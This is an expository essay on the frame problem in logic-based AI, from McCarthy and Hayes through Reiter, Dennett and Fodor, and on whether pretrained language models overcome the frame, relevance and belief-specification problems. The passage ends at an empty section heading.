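# The frame problem and belief specification in pretrained language models

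## The three problems and the claim about pretrained models

The frame problem is the problem of how to state, or compute, what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything it doesn't affect. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term in 1969, when artificial intelligence researchers commonly built an agent by writing down what it knew as sentences of logic and programming it to deduce what to do. This approach raised two further problems. Belief specification is the task of stating what an agent takes to be true, how confidently, and how both change with evidence, in a form that governs what the agent does. Simulability is whether someone can predict how a world will develop, or what an agent will do, by running a model of it forward.

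Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text. In the process, the models acquire many regularities about doors, kettles and people that nobody wrote down as rules. Some authors hold that this removes all or most of the older difficulties. To judge that claim, it helps to know what the difficulties were, because logicians had dealt with part of them long before language models existed, and another part was never about missing knowledge.

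### A robot with three actions

Suppose a household robot can open the front door, switch on the lamp and fill the kettle. Its designer keeps track of four fluents, which are properties of the world that can change over time: whether the door is open, whether the lamp is on, whether the kettle is full and whether the window is shut. Each of the robot's three actions changes exactly one fluent, and none affects the window.

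McCarthy and Hayes worked in a formal language called the situation calculus, in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. In that language the designer begins with three effect axioms, one for each action:

- DoorOpen(do(OpenDoor, s))
- LampOn(do(SwitchOn, s))
- KettleFull(do(FillKettle, s))

Now suppose the door is open while the robot fills the kettle. Anyone would conclude that the door is still open afterwards, but this does not follow from the axioms, because they don't rule out that filling the kettle closes the door. The entry *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an example in which someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. From axioms for the effects of painting and moving, one can prove that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue.

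To get the missing conclusions, the designer has to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change. For example, DoorOpen(do(FillKettle, s)) ↔ DoorOpen(s) means that the door is open after the robot fills the kettle if and only if it was open before. The table shows how many frame axioms the house requires.

| Action | Door open | Lamp on | Kettle full | Window shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
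| Open the door | effect | frame | frame | frame |
| Switch on the lamp | frame | effect | frame | frame |
| Fill the kettle | frame | frame | effect | frame |

That makes three effect axioms and nine frame axioms. In general, if there are M actions and N fluents, and each action changes k fluents, the designer writes M × (N − k) frame axioms. Since k is usually small, this is almost M × N. A robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents, one change per action, needs 20 effect axioms and 980 frame axioms. With 100 actions, 1,000 fluents and five changes per action, it needs 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms. Each new fluent also needs a new frame axiom for nearly every existing action, and it is easy to forget one.

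Listing whole states of the world instead of fluents makes the problem worse. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off. The bulbs have 1,024 possible configurations, and a designer who described actions state by state would have to go through all of them to explain a switch that affects a single bulb.

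### Inertia, and a gun that unloads itself

The obvious remedy is to replace the nine axioms with one general rule, which researchers call the common sense law of inertia: things stay as they are unless there is reason to think an action changed them. The exception in this rule is difficult to formalize.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never takes a conclusion away. If a sentence q follows from a set of sentences A, and B contains everything in A and more, then q follows from B too, since the old proof still goes through. Suppose, then, that the designer writes flatly that an open door stays open whatever the robot does, and a year later the robot gains the ability to close doors. The new axiom cannot override the old rule. It contradicts it, and from a contradiction every sentence follows. The designer could instead write the exceptions into the rule, but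 that requires knowing all of them in advance. (Moving an object leaves its colour alone, unless one moves it into a pot of paint.)

A default of this kind needs a non-monotonic logic, one in which new information can withdraw an earlier conclusion. Several such logics appeared from the late 1970s onwards. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* surveyed default reasoning in the programs of the day and counted a "frame default" among its varieties. McCarthy proposed circumscription, which his paper *Circumscription* describes as a rule for conjecturing that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it given the known facts. For example, if the known facts include that A, B and C are blocks, a program may conjecture that there are no other blocks. It can no longer draw that conclusion once the fact that D is a block is added.

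To capture inertia, researchers applied the idea to a property called abnormality. The general rule becomes:

f(s) ∧ ¬Abnormal(f, a, s) → f(do(a, s))

A fluent that holds before an action holds after it, unless the fluent is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. Circumscription keeps the set of abnormalities as small as the facts allow. For a while, people hoped this was a complete solution to the frame problem.

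Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that minimizing abnormalities can fail to give the intended conclusion. In their example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem, Fred is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at him. Shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. In the intended model, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, so the only departure from inertia is that his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot. In a second model, the gun unloads itself during the wait, so its being loaded is abnormal with respect to waiting, and Fred survives because the shot does nothing. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so minimizing them gives no reason to prefer the first model. It follows only that one or the other happened.

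Hanks and McDermott argued that the failure did not depend on the choice of non-monotonic logic or the representation of time, and concluded that the logics they had examined were inherently unable to represent this sort of default. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which changes happen as late as possible. This rule gives the right answer about Fred, because the gun's unloading comes earlier than his death, but Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that other examples were soon found where it gives the wrong answer.

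### Reiter's axiom

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that does without non-monotonic logic. He reorganised the description around fluents, with one successor state axiom for each:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺(a, s) stands for all the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for all those under which a makes F false. So F holds after an action if and only if the action made F true, or F already held and the action did not make it false.

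For the story about Fred, two axioms are enough:

- Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot)
- Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The first clause makes the gun loaded after the loading action. Waiting is neither loading nor shooting (given the usual assumption that differently named actions are different actions), so the gun is still loaded after the wait. Because the gun is loaded just before the shot, Alive is false afterward. There is no second model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, because the designer has listed everything that unloads it, and waiting is not on the list.

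The household robot now needs four successor state axioms instead of the earlier twelve axioms, and the robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 instead of 1,000. If the designer adds a fourth action, emptying the kettle, only the axiom for the kettle changes. The saving comes from the sign ≡, "if and only if", which is correct only if the designer has written down every way in which the fluent can change. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues rightly describe this as an assumption of complete information. If the list leaves out, say, a draught that blows doors shut, the robot will derive with certainty that the door is open even after a draught has shut it.

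Writing a short description is also a different problem from computing with it. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) accepts that successor state axioms handle the representational side of the frame problem but distinguishes an inferential side. Even with compact axioms, a program may have to work out the value of every fluent after each action, including the fluents that did not change. In practice, most programs of this kind used a shortcut that Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They updated the parts of the database that the action mentioned and left the rest alone.

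After these results, most researchers in logic-based AI stopped worrying about the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved" in its technical form, but notes that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. That verdict holds when the description of the domain is complete, which is not the case for a kitchen.

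### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

The ramification problem is the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects. If the robot takes a cup from the cupboard and a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* gives the example of a man who carries a plate with turkey on it from the kitchen to his easy chair. A planning system that assumes an action changes only what its definition mentions, as the STRIPS system of 1971 did, would still list the turkey as being in the kitchen. The definition of "carry" or "plate" can be patched to fix this, but each patch tends to create new errors.

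Inertia alone does not settle such cases. For example, suppose a lamp is on if and only if its two switches are both up or both down. At the start, switch a is up, switch b is down, and the lamp is off. When someone flips switch a, everybody expects the lamp to come on. But if switch b moved up at the same moment, the lamp could stay off and the law would still hold. Exactly two fluents change in each case, so a preference for few changes does not distinguish between them, much as it did not distinguish between the two outcomes for Fred. One repair is to divide the fluents into basic ones, which actions change directly, and derived ones. The program first updates the switches, then works out the lamp's state from the law. This gives the right answer because a person who understands lamps decided which fluents were basic.

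The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to succeed. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many further requirements the designer writes down, somebody will think of another. McCarthy then imagines posing the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a boat for two, to a man who refuses to play along. The man proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since nobody ruled one out. When the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and when told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

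McCarthy proposed that the program hold that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program would then circumscribe the things that prevent it, conjecturing that there are none beyond those that follow from what it knows. This conjecture is safe in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists except what the text and common sense provide, but a person standing on a river bank would treat it as a hypothesis. McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that assigning a low probability to things like a bridge would make this method unnecessary, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before bridges and sea monsters have entered their minds, so they don't yet have a set of possibilities to attach probabilities to.

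Researchers disagree about where the qualification problem arises. For Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, it arises mainly at the modelling stage, before anyone chooses a language for describing actions, and reflects the gap between a physical situation and any representation of it. That seems right, and it shows how much the solution to the frame problem depends on the designer. Reiter's axioms work when the designer has listed every cause of every change but, judging by the rowboat example, designers can never be sure they have done so outside small artificial worlds.

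### Dennett's robots

Dennett's essay opens with a story about three robots and a bomb. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has stored that fact but does not infer that the bomb will come out with the battery, and the explosion destroys it.

Its designers conclude that a robot should deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. They build R1D1, which sits in front of the wagon and deduces. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So the designers build R2D1, which also sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant. R2D1 sits still, finding thousands of irrelevant implications and putting each on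 a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 failed to derive a ramification of its action. The later two robots have the facts and valid ways of reasoning from them, but they run out of time because they examine things that don't matter. Frame axioms, however compact, would not have prevented this. Dennett calls this the frame problem too, though he knows he is stretching a term that McCarthy and Hayes meant more narrowly. We can call the wider difficulty the relevance problem, which is how an agent can consider what bears on its situation without first examining everything that does not. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, similarly defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus argued from this problem that this whole style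 of AI might be mistaken.

Relevance is hard to write down because it depends on context. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the action and its effects are the same whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard, but different effects matter. If it is making tea, it matters that someone can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning, it matters that the patch of shelf where the cup stood is now bare.

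Dennett also argues that more knowledge would not help by itself. Suppose R1D1 had perfect knowledge of the probability of every effect of its actions that it could detect. It assigns a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to the room containing no live elephants, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon when the wagon moves. It needs the last of these, but it can't tell that from the probabilities. Dennett says that a "walking encyclopedia" will walk over a cliff, despite all it knows about cliffs and gravity, unless its design lets it find the right piece of knowledge at the right time.

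### What the agent believes, and what happens next

So far the robot's picture of the house has been correct, though slow to use. Usually an agent has only partial information, and its designer must then specify its beliefs. Neither "belief specification" nor "simulability" has a standard definition, and the literature on reasoning about action covers both under other headings.

The closest formal notion is the belief state, an agent's summary of what it thinks the world is like, ideally a probability distribution over possible states. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe two main versions. In the simpler one, a belief state is the set of world states that the agent has not ruled out. The Bayesian one gives each state a probability. The household robot's four fluents allow 16 states, which make 65,535 different belief states of the first kind. Writing down one belief state of the second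 kind takes 15 numbers for the robot and 1,023 for the ten bulbs. Nobody writes these out by hand for a real house, so a designer needs a shorter description here as well.

An agent also has to update its belief state correctly after actions and observations. The paper's example is a computer that someone tries to shut down. The action succeeds with probability 0.9, so an agent that was certain the computer was on should now believe with probability 0.1 that it is still on. The agent then sees an indicator light. Suppose the light shows with probability 0.9 when the computer is on and 0.05 when it is off. The weights for on and off are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the new probability that the computer is on is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 2/3. The calculation is routine given these figures, but in most everyday situations nobody has them.

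Beliefs are also awkward to express in logic. Davis (1990), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, points out that John may know he is in Sacramento without knowing he is in the capital of California, because he thinks the capital is Los Angeles. Ordinary logic lets us replace one name for a thing with another, but this can fail in a sentence about what someone knows. Researchers devised several notations to handle such sentences. It was harder to decide which beliefs an agent has. Most theories credited an agent with implicit belief in everything that follows logically from its explicit beliefs, which is convenient but plainly false of people. It would be false of R1 too, which did not conclude that the bomb was on its way out of the room, although its stored facts implied it.

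McCarthy observed that it is often useful to analyse a program by ascribing beliefs to it when it is in certain states, whether or not it manipulates sentences internally. This is the normal case with language models, because nobody wrote their beliefs in and researchers must infer them from outputs or internal states. The requirement that a belief specification should govern what the agent does matters here, because a system might state that the bomb is on the wagon whenever someone asks and still plan as if it were not.

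Simulability has its closest formal relative in what Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call prediction, or progression: from a belief state and a description of an action, compute the next belief state. Anything that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action counts as a world model, whether it is a set of successor state axioms, a physics engine or a neural network. To simulate is to apply the model again and again, feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point. In the Bayesian version the probability of a state s′ after action a is

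b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × p(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over all states s, b(s) is the agent's present probability for s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads from s to s′. For this to work the present state must contain everything that bears on the next one. The model also needs some account of events that the agent does not cause, including what other agents do. They have beliefs and aims of their own, so to run a model of them forward one has to specify those as well, and the Sacramento difficulty returns.

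Exact simulation is often impossible, and it is often unnecessary because the features that matter for a decision may be easy to predict. Davis imagines a driver at the top of a cliff who is choosing between the winding road down and driving over the edge. With an exact description of the car and the cliff, one could perhaps compute the fall. But the driver lacks that description, the computation would be enormous, and the result would apply only to this car and this cliff. Using common sense, the driver can conclude from far less information that going over the edge would be disastrous, and the same reasoning applies to other cars and cliffs.

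The similar word "simulatability" has a different meaning in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. There it refers to whether an explanation of a model lets someone predict the model's output. Questions of simulability more often involve using a model to predict something else, such as a kitchen, a market or a person.

### What a pretrained model is supposed to change

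A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers pretrain the model by adjusting the network on an enormous body of text to improve those probabilities. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, a reasoning model or an agent by training it further on instructions, on judgements of its answers by people or other models, or on tasks with checkable results. A language agent is a program that uses such a model to choose actions. It usually adds memory, such as a file of notes, and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Developers don't have to write frame axioms at any of these steps.

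To predict text well, a model has to learn much about what the text describes. For example, stories in which someone fills a kettle do not usually then report that the front door has closed, and a person who carries a plate of turkey to a chair eats it there. A model learns such regularities in training and can use them even though nobody wrote them down as rules. They make up its implicit world knowledge, and they are the reason to think the old problems might have gone away. But the claim that the problems have gone away has stronger and weaker versions, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

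The weakest version of the claim is that the model supplies the missing knowledge. Dennett used the term "installation problem" for the task of giving an agent all the information it needs to plan in a changing world. He divided the problem into what information to install and what format or mechanism to install it in. Designers who worked by hand got stuck on the first part because the list of facts is endless (mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, opening the refrigerator does not set off a nuclear war). With pretraining, they would not have to write the list. This version of the claim could be true even if the model often failed to use the knowledge it had.

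The next version, which is much stronger, adds that the model applies the knowledge reliably. It would take the bomb into account while planning to fetch the battery, without being prompted about bombs, and its picture of the house would still be correct after a hundred actions. If a system updates that picture correctly 99 times in 100, and nothing corrects its errors, it has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred independent updates without a mistake. The relevance problem also arises here. R1D1 would have answered direct questions about wagons and bombs correctly, so a model's correct answers to such questions are good evidence for the weakest version of the claim but much poorer evidence for this one.

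The strongest version is that the model does all this without post-training on tasks, a separate record of beliefs, or an external simulator or program that checks its plans. Only this version implies that pretraining itself removes the difficulties. It is hard to test on the systems most people use, because those have had extensive post-training and many run inside software that keeps notes for them. These additions may explain part of such a system's success. If a pretrained model without additions loses track of the kettle, but the same model does not when it can keep notes, the failure is evidence against the strongest version but not against the other two.

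## Theoretical arguments for and against the claim

### Learning the defaults from text

The case for the claim starts from how developers score a model during pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the next token (a word or part of a word), and its penalty is −log p. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Suppose that in a story Ana opens the front door, fills the kettle and hears the cat, and the next sentence begins "The cat ran out through the open". A model that gives "door" a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, while one that gives it 0.01, because nothing in its calculation reflects that the door is still open, has a penalty of 4.6. Training therefore favours a model that predicts as though filling a kettle does not affect doors, even though this is not stated in the story.

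Probabilities also avoid the problem with monotonic logic. It can be very likely that the door is open given that Ana filled the kettle, and unlikely given that she filled the kettle and a gust of wind blew through the hall. These statements don't contradict each other, and nobody has to write the exception into a rule beforehand. McCarthy doubted that probabilities would help, because people have no ready list of possibilities to attach them to. A language model has no such list either, but it assigns probabilities to tokens, so every continuation gets some probability, including one in which a sea monster swallows McCarthy's rowboat.

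Text also supplies a vocabulary, which matters because the law of inertia, that most actions leave most things as they were, holds only for the right choice of properties. Fodor illustrated this with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, in which any particle counts as a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so the law fails. Logicians avoided fridgeons by choosing sensible fluents. A language model learns from people who have words for doors and kettles but not for properties like being a fridgeon, so it adopts those people's choice of properties without anyone having to justify it.

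The weak point is that what people write differs from what happens. Writers rarely report that a door stayed open, and doors probably jam more often in stories than in real houses. A model can often infer the unreported fact from later text, as in the cat example. But training rewards it for predicting the text, not for being right about the door, and the model has little to learn from when writers consistently leave something out.

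Critics sometimes dismiss the argument because a language model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. They accept that prediction pushes a model's internal states to track grammar, but regard it as a further question whether those states represent the world. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much meaning structure alone can carry. Given sentences with nonsense in place of the content words, language models recovered much of the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". This is good evidence that patterns in text carry meaning, but it doesn't show whether a model could still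 give the chair's location correctly ten sentences later.

### How a prompt can specify beliefs

So far the argument covers regularities that most writers share. Belief specification also requires a way to fix what one particular agent takes to be true, and a pretraining corpus mixes the beliefs of millions of people who disagree. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a model trained on such a mixture could still write as someone with a consistent set of beliefs. He describes the origin of a text in three steps. An agent with beliefs B and desires D comes from a population, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

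(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". Developers train the model on the utterances alone, so what it learns is a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of utterances over the whole population. By ordinary probability, an ideal model of this kind that has seen a context c should then predict the next words u as follows:

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | B, D, c) × p(B, D | c)

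The sum runs over all combinations of beliefs and desires, and the last factor is the probability that the author has a given combination, given the context. The prediction is therefore a weighted average over all the authors who could have written the context, and each new sentence changes the weights.

In a simple example, a language model learns from two authors who write about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. A physicist writes 30 per cent of the texts and says with probability 0.95 that the two objects land together. A novice writes the other 70 per cent and says so with probability 0.1. With no other context, the model should predict "together" with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355.

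Suppose the prompt also contains a sentence about air resistance that the physicist would write with probability 0.6 and the novice with probability 0.05. The weights become 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the physicist and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the novice. The probability that the physicist is writing rises from 0.3 to 0.84, and the prediction of "together" rises to 0.81. The prompt specifies the belief by making one author more likely than the other, without stating how the objects fall.

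Andreas got a similar effect from a version of GPT-3. When the prompt described a character called Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball and the leaf would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then corrected the mistake. However, OpenAI had already trained this version to follow instructions, so the example doesn't show what pretraining achieves by itself.

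Andreas's toy experiment gives cleaner evidence. He invented an encyclopedia in which some authors believed a set of propositions A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and the rest only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network had evidently learned to represent the type of author whose article it was continuing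 and to use that representation when generating text, although the beliefs in this experiment were only short lists of propositions.

A prompt can also make one set of aims more likely. Andreas cites TruthfulQA, a test made of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt, and 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought the figure below 20 per cent. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. Models still gave wrong answers to 42 per cent of the questions with the Professor Smith prompt, so asking for a truthful author doesn't guarantee a well-informed one.

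This improves on writing down 1,023 numbers for ten light bulbs, but it is an odd way to specify a belief. Andreas notes that when the authors in a corpus disagree about a proposition, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold any belief about it, since beliefs belong to the author whom the context suggests. A designer who wants a household robot to treat the window as shut must therefore hope that no later sentence points to an author who thinks otherwise. If both authors remain possible, the average of their beliefs may match neither one, as the 0.355 above matches neither the physicist's belief nor the novice's. Because each sampled word joins the context, chance can also determine which author the model continues as, so two runs from the same prompt may end with different beliefs.

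### Relevance and the regress of contexts

Even if the prompt fixes what the agent believes, the agent must still work out which beliefs are relevant to its situation, and Fodor argued that none can be ruled out in advance. He compared everyday decisions to how scientists confirm theories, where any fact might turn out to matter. Whether the robot can make tea depends on the kettle, but a letter from the water company about repairs in the street is also relevant, as is anything that casts doubt on the letter. Relevance in this sense depends on everything the agent believes, so it can't be assigned to each fact separately. Fodor called this difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining in computational terms how people decide what to believe.

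Fast search does not remove the frame problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But this does not explain how a system could work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins in the first place.

Dreyfus argued that more knowledge wouldn't help either. Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, illustrates Dreyfus's argument with a bet on a racehorse. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's record. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought a program could do the same if its designers gave it a "frame", a complete set of rules for using these factors. But the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood might decide the race. If the designers add another frame for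 deciding when allergies matter, the program needs a further frame to recognise when that one applies. Dreyfus described the result as "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

The regress argument is strong against hand-written rules for relevance, but it carries over poorly to neural networks. The regress arises because each rule needs a further rule to say when it applies. In a trained network, the context changes the calculation directly, through numerical weights that training has set, and no further rule has to select them. Dreyfus himself looked for a similar solution in Walter Freeman's work on the brain, which he admired. In Freeman's account, past experience shapes a set of stable patterns of activity that classify possible responses.

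Defenders of Dreyfus can answer that a model may end the regress without correctly identifying what is relevant. Dreyfus complained that the robots Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s and 1990s, which had no central model of the world, reacted to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant. A language model could have a subtler form of the same fault if it has learned cues that usually indicate relevance and follows them even when they don't. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

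### What attention selects

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose central part, the attention mechanism, looks like an answer to Fodor. For the token it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers q, and for each token j that it can draw on, another list k_j. Token j then receives the weight

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q·k_i / √d)

where q·k_j is larger the better the two lists match, d is their length, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The network combines information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Millière and Buckner give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". If the scores q·k_j / √d for "class", "student" and "chose" were 3, 1 and 0, and these were the only tokens available, their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

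The weights depend on context, because the same word produces different lists of numbers in different contexts. *Noosemia* (2025) describes this as a form of holism, in which each token gets its meaning from its relations to the others in the context window, the text the model can process at once. Fodor's holism is broader, because he holds that relevance depends on everything the agent believes, and a context window seldom contains all of that.

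Attention compares the current token with every available token in the window and gives each at least a tiny weight, even if it is irrelevant. For a text of 10,000 tokens, one attention calculation in one layer takes about 50 million comparisons. Dennett's R2D1 also considered everything and ran out of time, but a transformer makes its comparisons in parallel and stops after a fixed number of layers. This fixed limit settles Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, but the problem returns when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, because something must then determine how many steps are enough. Andreas points out that planning algorithms often need an open-ended search, which a network of fixed depth can't perform in general, and that written steps use up space in the window.

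Attention, then, does select what is relevant, but only from what is already in the context window. The network's weights supply some missing facts, so a prompt need not state that a bomb on a wagon will move with the wagon. For others, such as the contents of this morning's letter from the water company, a person or a program has to put the text in the window. A language agent can search its files for the letter, but only if something prompts it to look, which is the question about bananas and mandolins again. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a related "prediction frame problem", in which current models remain tied to their training data and can't keep learning as they meet new uses of language. Putting new information in the window avoids this problem for as long as the information stays there.

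### Does the argument count against people too?

Fodor's argument has to allow for the fact that people can make tea and bet on horses. McDermott replied in the 1980s that people manage without solving the problem as Fodor states it. They often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players do. Dietrich and Fields connect the difficulty to a commitment to ideal rationality in Fodor's theory of the mind. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) concede that their own theory of relevance does not solve the problem as Fodor defines it, but argue that nobody should take that version too seriously. They think the useful question is how a mind that can't know in advance what will be relevant can still have expectations about it that are better than arbitrary. Learning to predict a large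 body of text is at least a plausible source of such expectations.

Fodor replied to the appeal to human limits that if people consider only part of what they know, something must determine which part, and pointing out that they make mistakes does not explain what does. He is right, but an engineer can build a system that selects what to consider well without being able to explain how it does so. Fodor's argument therefore still shows that the selection needs an explanation, but it is much weaker as a proof that a language model must fail.

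Chow (2013) notes that much of the controversy about the frame problem in human cognition concerns tractability, or whether the computation could finish in a reasonable time. A transformer's computation does finish in a reasonable time, so the dispute about language models is mainly about accuracy. It is fair to expect a model to overlook important things about as rarely as a competent person does.

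Language may even be part of how people meet that standard. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, suggests that sentences combine the outputs of separate, specialised parts of the mind, in a way a computer could carry out in reasonable time. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, also treats language as a way to call up the knowledge a person needs at a given moment, but holds that intelligence involves far more than language. On this view, a language model could be good at finding relevant knowledge and still need something else to reason with that knowledge.

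### Retrieval without coherence

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, work with this division. They describe the frame problem as one of retrieval: from everything we know, how do we select just the parts that matter for a particular question? Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, put it in symbols. If K is all of a person's background knowledge, τ the problem and A the answer, the ideal is to compute P(A | τ, K). Since that would take too long, the person picks a small relevant part K′ and relies on the approximation

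P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

In this system, a language model proposes what belongs in K′ and writes it as a small probabilistic program. An ordinary Bayesian inference algorithm then computes the answer from the program, so the language model doesn't have to combine the evidence itself.

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. Participants estimated, for example, how strong an athlete was and who would win the next match. In the hardest version, the stories included remarks added by other participants, such as that someone had taken an energy drink. The system's estimates were closer to people's than those of the same language model alone, and the difference was largest in the hardest version. Wong and colleagues suggest that language models are better at retrieving relevant knowledge than at fitting it into a coherent picture. For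 example, the model alone sometimes reversed its estimate of a fast runner's ability after a single surprising loss, despite all the other evidence.

This supports the weakest version of the claim and counts against the stronger ones, but not heavily. The researchers measured how closely the answers resembled people's, not whether they were correct. Only 20 people judged the stories in the hardest version. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B as the language model and expect newer models trained for reasoning to do better.

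Their system also ran into the frame problem in its original form. Its programs often failed to carry an injury, such as a pulled shoulder, over into later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for reasoning about time. So even in this system, people had to supply part of the reasoning about what persists.

In this notation, Fodor's objection is that the only direct way to check that K′ is good enough is to compare its answer with the answer from K, and computing the answer from K is what retrieval was supposed to avoid. The best reply is that a system can learn from experience which selections tend to work. Wong and colleagues (2023) left open whether a series of small models built on demand could, even in principle, approximate coherent reasoning in one larger model.

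### Changing one belief at a time

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, argues that if language models hold their knowledge as statistical associations between strings, nobody can isolate a single belief and update it. Degrees of confidence then attach to phrasings rather than propositions, and similarity replaces entailment. He blames this for a mistake he says leading models frequently make. When told that a car needs washing and the car wash is only 100 metres away, they advise walking, even though the car has to be there. He gives no figure for how often this happens.

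Soru proposes to store propositions explicitly, each with an identifier and a probability, and to require that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B. A system that assigns probability 0.9 to an object being a cup but 0.6 to it being a container breaks this rule, and a program could detect and repair the error. He imagines a security camera that records somebody with a box at the garden gate at 22:04. Whether this is a courier or a burglar depends partly on whether the household expects a delivery. If the household cancels its order, one stored probability changes, and so does the conclusion.

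The proposal is attractive for anyone who has to inspect or correct an agent's beliefs, but Soru has not built or tested such a system, and his objection is hard to reconcile with Fodor's. For Fodor, any belief may bear on any other, so changing one entry usually means changing others, and finding out which ones is the ramification problem. The camera handles this because someone has already specified how an order bears on the purpose of a visit. For 1,000 propositions, a table of how each one bears on every other has about a million entries, and a table of how each pair bears on every other has about a billion. Soru acknowledges this growth and hopes, much as designers who wrote frame axioms by hand had hoped, that most entries can be left out or computed from others.

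He says a pure language model would refute him if it kept its degrees of confidence coherent when someone paraphrased or translated a question, and combined them correctly across all the cases a proposition covers. He also allows that fragments of an explicit framework may already exist inside a model's weights, and maintains that this would only strengthen the case for building one. That may be true for engineers who want records they can audit. But admitting that such fragments may exist considerably weakens his objection to the claim about pretraining, because a model that had learned such a structure from text would be an example of what the claim describes.

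### Where the two sides expect different results

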